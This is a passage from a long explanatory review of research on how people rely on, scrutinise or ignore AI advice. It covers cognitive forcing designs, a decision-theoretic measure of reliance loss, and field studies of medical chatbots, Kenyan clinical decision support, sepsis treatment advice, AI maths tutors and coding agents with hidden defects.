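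Buçinca and colleagues suggest treating a proxy task as a strong form of forcing, and infer that people will perform better on proxy tasks than on decisions with simple explanations. Their results support this only for cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The experiment supports the premise that people miss mistakes they could have caught. It doesn't test whether some explanations lose more of their effectiveness than others when attention is optional, because all the forcing designs used the same kind of explanation.

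Even the evidence about thinking is indirect. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that researchers have no simple way to measure how far people engage mentally with a decision. People in the 2021 experiment rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5) and without it (2.86), so their ratings give no sign of extra effort.

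Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a change in how much effort people save by copying the AI. If the clerk has to wait 30 seconds for the software's advice, copying it no longer saves her much time, and she may as well read the invoice while she waits. On this view, forcing can work even if she had no bias for it to interrupt.

### Whether people liked the designs that helped them

People rated the forcing designs slightly lower than simple explanations for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and preference (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The researchers' claim that people dislike what helps them is therefore based mainly on correlations between ratings and performance. The table shows the direction of each significant correlation with finding the right ingredient.

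| Rating | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | Negative | Not significant |
| Wanting to use the system often | Negative | Negative |
| Finding the task difficult | Positive | Negative |
| Finding the system complex | Not significant | Negative |

When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked it more did worse. This makes sense for trust, which was also associated with overreliance. But people who liked the system more also did worse when the AI was right, so following it more can't be the only reason. This suggests that the correlation partly reflects differences between people rather than between designs. People who were worse at the task may have been more grateful for help.

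The average ratings are more useful than these correlations for choosing between designs. They slightly favoured simple explanations over forcing. A developer who followed the ratings would have lost almost no accuracy over all meals, but would have chosen the type of design with which people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, but thinks professionals making high-stakes decisions may accept them. An experiment that pays people to finish can't test either prediction.

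### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by need for cognition, which they measured with four questions. Each cell below gives the result with simple explanations, then with forcing.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 66% → 68% | 45% → 44% |
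| Best complete answer, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Overreliance | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Preference (1–5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people with a low need for cognition. The evidence for this is weak. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The improvement in complete answers and the fall in overreliance were statistically significant only in the group with a high need for cognition, but that doesn't show that the groups responded differently.

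With simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking accepted more of the AI's mistakes than people who don't. But the second group's lower overreliance wasn't a sign of vigilance. When the AI was wrong, they chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who enjoy thinking. They were also much less accurate across all meals.

Forcing significantly lowered trust and preference only in the high group, which benefited from it at least as much as the other group did. A developer who surveyed these users would therefore have heard the strongest objections to forcing from people it helped.

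Later evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a study that found effects similar to those in the 2021 experiment. But Cau (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition who assessed loan applications with an AI's help.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

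Forcing could improve decisions by changing how often people follow the AI or by helping them choose when to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to separate the two. They look at cases in which a person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person takes the AI's answer. They then compare four scores:

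- *B* is the person's actual score.
- *R*₀ is the better of two fixed strategies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers using all the information in each case.
- *R*ₘ is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the person.

The two kinds of loss are

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

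discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by *R* − *R*₀ expresses it as a share of what a person could gain by choosing well between the two answers.

Suppose the clerk, working alone, is right on 16 of 24 invoices and the software is right on 18. Both are right on 12 and both are wrong on two. They disagree on the other ten, where the software is right on six and the clerk on four. Always following the software gives a score of 18. A careful reader who could tell which was right in every disagreement would get the ideal score of 22.

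| | Advice shown at once | Clerk answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the software when they disagree | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Of these, software right | 5 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 17 | 18 |
| Best possible at that reliance level | 19 | 22 |
| Reliance loss | 0.75 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this invented example, the clerk reaches the ideal reliance level by answering first, but she gains only one correct decision because she still follows the software in the wrong cases. Her losses in the first column add up to more than 1, so she would have done better following the software every time.

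Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and saw an AI's recommendation either at once or after giving their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

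In the meals task, by contrast, people seem to have become more selective about the AI's advice. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who looks carefully at a photograph of a meal may notice bread that the AI missed, but they can't tell from a defendant's profile whether the defendant will be arrested again. Extra thought can help people tell good advice from bad only if it turns up evidence about whether the AI is right.

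How well people tell good AI advice from bad can also matter more than how often they follow it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Forcing these people to think first would have helped them little if it only made them more sceptical.

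The framework assumes that people form their own answer and consult the AI before they decide. When attention to the AI is optional, they may do neither. Guo and colleagues advise researchers to design experiments that fit these assumptions, for example by making people answer first. But an experiment that does this to measure reliance accurately may not show how much people rely on an AI they are free to ignore.

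### How a first answer affects later advice

After giving a first answer, people may judge advice partly by how sure they feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, even after accounting for whether each answer was right. So some of the confidence that kept people from switching was unrelated to who was right, which could add to discrimination loss.

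Seeing other evidence first can also weaken an AI's influence. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. This would protect them from a misleading summary, but it could also stop a good one from correcting a mistaken impression.

### Making people engage with the AI's reasons

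Some later designs come closer to a proxy task because they direct attention to the AI's reasoning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before their final review, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, which resembles counterfactual simulation. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

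Overreliance was lowest among people asked about assumptions and highest among those asked what would happen if a step changed, even though the questions about changed steps were the most like a proxy task and people rated them as more helpful. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions, so making people think about the AI's plan did not reliably help.

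A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. The paper reports that questions about assumptions more than halved the adjusted odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions. But the adjusted ranking of the four groups is exactly the reverse of the unadjusted one. The adjusted analysis also shows more accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show less. The statistical model may have had accurate and inaccurate feedback swapped. If so, questions about assumptions helped considerably, rather than doing harm as the adjusted results indicate.

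Partial explanations have given a clearer positive result. They leave out some of the AI's reasoning, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People appreciated comparison information, but it did not necessarily have this effect.

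Other results are less encouraging. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found that forcing can make uncritical acceptance worse.

Forcing may also direct people to the wrong information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. If the software recommends paying an invoice, a clerk who has to study its reasons may still not see the reasons for holding the invoice.

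### Whether forcing helps people learn

Extra thought that doesn't immediately improve accuracy could still be worthwhile if it taught people to make better decisions later. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note that people don't seem to learn about a task from an AI that gives both a recommendation and an explanation. Giving only the explanation may help, because people then have to reach the answer themselves.

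The researchers built software that chose among four kinds of help for each decision about exercise prescriptions, based on factors including the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. Using data they collected from 142 people, they trained one version to maximise immediate accuracy and another to maximise learning, which they measured with questions after the assisted decisions. They then tested these versions in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

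The accuracy version consistently helped people make better decisions, whatever their need for cognition. People learned significantly more from the learning version than from the accuracy version only if they had a low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment. So learning was harder to improve than accuracy, which the researchers attribute partly to a weak signal in the data and partly to a lack of techniques that reliably help people learn.

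The trained software also showed that people with a low need for cognition rarely requested advice when it was available on demand. For them, a button meant to encourage thought may be no different from having no AI. Choosing the kind of help case by case could avoid this and also limit the drawbacks of forcing people to think first. In the 2021 experiment, forcing was beneficial only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, so software that could estimate its own chance of error might interrupt people only when that chance was high.

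## Whether laboratory decisions predict decisions in clinics, schools and offices

In the argument from optional attention, decision tasks are the standard that proxy tasks fail to meet. A defender of proxy tasks can object that a laboratory decision is also a proxy. Someone who earns $5 for judging the fat in photographs of meals isn't planning anyone's diet, and in Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification that task is human-grounded evaluation, just like forward simulation. If a decision task and a proxy task give conflicting results for a design, we can't tell from the conflict alone which task better predicts what a dietitian would do.

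Leaving people free to ignore the AI in a decision task helps predict real decisions only if they use that freedom in the laboratory much as they would at work. There are several reasons to think they might not.

| In most laboratory tasks | In most workplaces | Likely effect of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants are paid strangers | People know the subject | Less effective scrutiny |
| The AI is wrong in a fifth of cases or more | Mistakes are often rarer | More scrutiny |
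| A mistake costs a small bonus at most | A mistake can lose money or harm a patient | Less scrutiny |
| One short session has one task | People use the AI for months, alongside other work | More consultation and scrutiny |

These effects work against each other, so a laboratory could overstate or understate how much attention an AI will get.

The evidence on whether higher stakes reduce overreliance is mixed. Larger bonuses did so in the maze experiments, but a supposedly life-threatening disease did not in Johnson's diagnosis task. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and some said they checked important work more carefully. One also said they had stopped checking an AI after seeing it do a good job, which suggests that frequent planted mistakes keep people unusually alert. These are self-reports, but they agree with the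 directions in the table. Error rates can also affect which design is better. In the meals experiment, examples beat ingredient lists only if the AI was wrong more than about 17% of the time.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied time pressure. They gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Software recorded each person's work and divided it into *n* steps, and the researchers then simulated how many steps, *m*, the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is

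(*m* − *n*) / *m*.

The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit, equivalent to taking 11 steps over work that would otherwise have taken 20, and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. People with the one-hour limit also reused the AI's output more directly. Both groups rated their mental load almost the same, so a questionnaire would not have shown the difference.

This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because the researchers assumed from earlier work that time pressure increases reliance and used the result to show that their score works. People can also hand over more steps and still check them carefully. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, a 30-second limit did not make people ask for more help, perhaps because typing a question saves little time on a half-minute task.

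### Trained tutors and online participants

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online on the same task, to test the effect of using participants from outside the profession. Everyone read guidelines on how to praise students, for instance by mentioning effort rather than ability, and then judged whether tutors' remarks were effective praise, with advice from GPT-4. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was wrong on 4 of every 20, but never on the first five, to keep people from losing confidence in it early.

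| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Overreliance | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Underreliance | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The online participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes and rejected less of its good advice than the tutors did. Much of this overreliance was chance agreement, since 52% of the tutors' answers and 54% of the online participants' answers matched the AI's wrong verdicts even when people worked without the AI. Seeing the verdicts added about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the online participants.

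A study of online participants alone would therefore have overstated how much the AI misled tutors. It would also have overstated how much the advice helped them, because the tutors overruled so much of it that their accuracy barely changed. If the rates in the table stayed fixed, the tutors would do better than the online participants only if the AI were wrong in more than about 43% of cases.

The tutors were no more accurate than the others when working alone, and their average age was 22. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who feel qualified to disagree with an AI than about people who know much more.

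For a developer, it matters more whether both groups do better with the same design. Everyone saw the AI's reasons as text in one round and as highlighted words in another. The tutors averaged 72.6% accuracy with text and 70.7% with highlights, while the online participants averaged 74.8% with text and 76.2% with highlights. This reversal is probably noise, because neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Both kinds made people take longer over each decision, which suggests that they at least looked at the reasons. The researchers point out that a busy teacher working late at night might skip them.

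### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

People can also decide badly after consulting an AI that can answer correctly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose among five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The study randomly assigned them to use one of three language models from 2024 or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

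The researchers also tested the models alone and with simulated users. A simulated user was another language model instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge, ask the chatbot for help and then answer the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a language model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
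| Real users with a language model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Low consultation can't explain these results, because everyone assigned to a language model had to use it at least once per problem. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole description. This 26-point drop reflects poor communication from the user to the AI. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and added more later in only seven of those. The models also misread some messages. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

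At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users named an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking from the model's suggestions. Users may have scrutinised the suggestions poorly, but people without medical training have little to check a diagnosis against. The models may equally have communicated poorly, by listing possibilities without making clear which was most likely. Making these users read more carefully might therefore not have helped much.

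Sick people would have more reason than these participants to take care, but they would have to notice and describe their own symptoms, whereas participants could copy them from a written description.

Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. They did better on average and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores were also weak predictors of which problems real people would find hard. With GPT-4o, each 10-point increase in simulated users' accuracy on level of care went with an increase of about 3 points in real users' accuracy. There was no detectable relationship for naming conditions, although the estimates are imprecise because there were only ten problems per model. Models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions predicted real users' performance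 no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

### Doctors and clinical officers

Professional knowledge does not guarantee that people will use good advice well. Bean and colleagues cite experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. They also cite a study in which doctors with a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than those without one, and again did worse than the model alone. These overall scores can't show whether a doctor ignored the advice or considered it and wrongly rejected it.

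In ordinary practice, doctors might not ask an AI for advice at all. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they used language models mainly in ambiguous cases, typically after forming their own view. If so, an experiment that shows advice on every case includes many easy cases in which they would not have asked for it, and may show it earlier than they would have wanted.

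*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, to provide care with or without a language model in their record-keeping software. For officers who had the model, it commented automatically as they wrote up each visit, and they were free to ignore its comments.

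Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The AI might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

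The written records improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not measurably improve. Because the AI commented on what officers wrote, it may have improved their notes more than their care. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, so surveying them would not have shown whether their care had improved.

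The software showed a red alert when it judged that something in the notes was wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts.

| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
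| Experts thought the officer's response was justified | 28.4% |

The experts found 716 responses unjustified but judged only 82 pieces of advice neutral or worse, so in at least 634 cases an officer responded badly to good advice. The more common problem here was probably failing to act fully on correct advice, whereas laboratory studies have concentrated on people who accept an AI's mistakes.

The alerts appeared automatically, so low consultation is not the cause. Some officers may not have read them, which would be poor scrutiny. Others may have read an alert and disagreed, found it unclear, or lacked the test or medicine it called for. The adherence figures can't separate these reasons, which have different remedies. A forced pause might help an officer who hadn't read the alert, but not one whose clinic had run out of the medicine.

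*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of records from 16 Kenyan clinics, also found evidence of overreliance. Doctors examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those cases the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes, although some clinicians may have been planning the same thing already. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. These error rates are well below those of most laboratory tasks, but a clinician who sees dozens of patients a day would still see harmful advice regularly.

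### Advice that changed choices it did not recommend

Most laboratory tasks let people either accept or reject an AI's answer. Doctors can also adapt it, as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 228 critical care physicians. Treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, involves deciding how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each doctor chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each of four to six difficult cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists had already rated every plan.

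The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see one recommended plan, two or three plans to consider, or one to three plans to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice. The table shows how often the doctors chose a plan with the panel's highest rating for the case, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice | Chose a best plan | If they had always followed the advice |
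|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Plans to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Plans to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice produced significantly better decisions than working alone, but doctors did significantly better with one recommended plan than with plans to avoid. The researchers had expected the less direct kinds of advice to encourage independent thought. Instead, some doctors found several conflicting options confusing, which suggests that the AI communicated poorly. Preference matched performance in this experiment, as the doctors shown plans to avoid made the fewest good decisions, and 23 of them wrote that they would rather see what to do.

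The doctors also did far better with the recommended plan than they would have by copying it, whereas the average participant in the meals experiments would have done better by copying the AI. This is partly because the doctors had expertise and partly because the researchers deliberately chose complex cases, which this AI handled less well. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in complex cases.

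Seeing a recommended plan raised the share of doctors who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%. It also affected how often they chose a neighbouring plan, which matched the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended a litre of fluid without vasopressors, a doctor might give the litre and add one vasopressor.

| Chose a neighbouring plan | Without advice | With the recommended plan |
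|---|---|---|
| When the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| When the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Doctors chose neighbouring plans less often when the advice was good, and many of them presumably switched to the recommendation itself. They seem to have chosen neighbouring plans more often when the advice was poor, though that increase alone could be chance (p = .09). The difference between the two shifts was statistically significant. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would count choosing a neighbouring plan as rejecting the advice, and would miss this influence.

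Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI made doctors reconsider the case and then improve on its plan. Several doctors wrote that it made them think harder. But when the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be among the best than plans further away, so even doctors who stayed close to the recommendation without thinking would often have chosen a good plan. With only six cases, the experiment can't show whether doctors would adapt advice as successfully when the best plan was on the other side of the grid.

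The advice was always on the screen, so the experiment did not measure whether doctors would choose to consult it. The doctors were also unusually willing participants, since only 247 of the 1,691 physicians on the researchers' lists took part. They received $75 and spent a median of 18 minutes on written cases. Using professionals instead of lay participants removes only one of the differences between the laboratory and the workplace.

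### AI tutors in two school systems

Unlike most decision aids, an AI tutor is meant to help students learn, not just get the answer right. But students still choose whether to ask it for help and whether to think about its reply.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied optional use of an AI tutor over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions doing exercises on the website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Students had to practice but could choose whether to ask the tutor for help.

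In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match messaged the tutor at least once. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. If the tutor helps only when students use it after mistakes, and helps equally each time, the median student got about a sixth of the benefit that a study with compulsory use would find.

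In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but students did not detectably use it more, so the effort of clicking was apparently not the main obstacle. Students still had to work out what to say to the tutor. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions and 12.6% were messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Poor communication may therefore have contributed to low use, although a tutor that asks questions naturally gets short answers.

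The program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what other research found for Khan Academy without AI. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor, so it can't show how much the tutor contributed. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

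Students can avoid an AI tutor even when schools set aside time for it. LA School Report describes another program in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers made the AI tutor part of the lesson. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 classes, half of which used Google's Gemini in its Guided Learning mode. In those classes, the teacher introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in classes without Gemini (95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49).

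| | Tennessee | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to use the tutor | Students | Teachers |
| Students | Behind in mathematics, in small groups | Whole classes, working in pairs |
| Length | Two school years | Eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Remedial teaching, often with other practice software | Ordinary lessons |
| Test | The district's regular national test | A test written to match the curriculum |
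| Tutor | Khanmigo | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro |

The contrast fits the idea that a tutor helps more when students don't have to decide to open it, but any of the differences listed in the table could explain part of the gap in results. A good lesson plan and a class discussion might raise scores without any AI. Students who were already strong at mathematics gained more in Sierra Leone, and the Tennessee program excluded most such students. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so ordinary lessons there may also have been easier to improve on. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used it.

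Use of the tutor also means something different in each trial. Google and Fab AI report that 69% of students used Gemini for at least 12 hours, but this figure comes mainly from attendance records, so a student who watched a partner type would count as a user. The conversations were on topic, with only 5% focused on getting direct answers. To isolate the effect of optional use, a trial would have to give every class the same tutor and lessons, and randomly vary whether the teacher or the student decided when to open it.

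### Attention while an AI agent works

In some office work, people now hand an entire task to an AI agent, which carries out many steps before returning a result. Their attention can drift while the agent works, in a way that a series of short decisions does not allow. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues about giving an agent instructions, doing something else and coming back only to look at what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Several people realised that they had not been checking properly only after something had visibly gone wrong.

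To study such lapses directly, the researchers had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use an AI agent to write short pieces of code. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an obvious defect in two, and had a hidden defect in two. The automatic checks that people had to run caught the obvious defects but not the hidden ones, and the instructions said that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

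Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The other 43 escaped for several reasons.

| What the person did | Hidden defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
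| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, would expose the error, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

People left in 43 defects, mainly because their checks could not reveal the defect or because they misread the result. Low consultation played no part, since everyone had to use the agent. People did some extra checking in 37 of the 43 cases, and some asked the AI to test its own code. Researchers who counted clicks or tests would have recorded all this as attention. Confidence was no better as a guide, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects.

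Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they didn't), though the repair itself must have taken some of that time.

Obvious mistakes seem to have made people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive, but it supports the concern that planted mistakes keep laboratory participants more alert than they would be at work.

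Feedback may have had a similar effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could account for some of this. The agent had given them defective code in four of the six tasks. Someone whose agent is usually right, and who learns of a hidden defect months later or never, would have much less reason to look for one. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and they would have checked more if the work had mattered.
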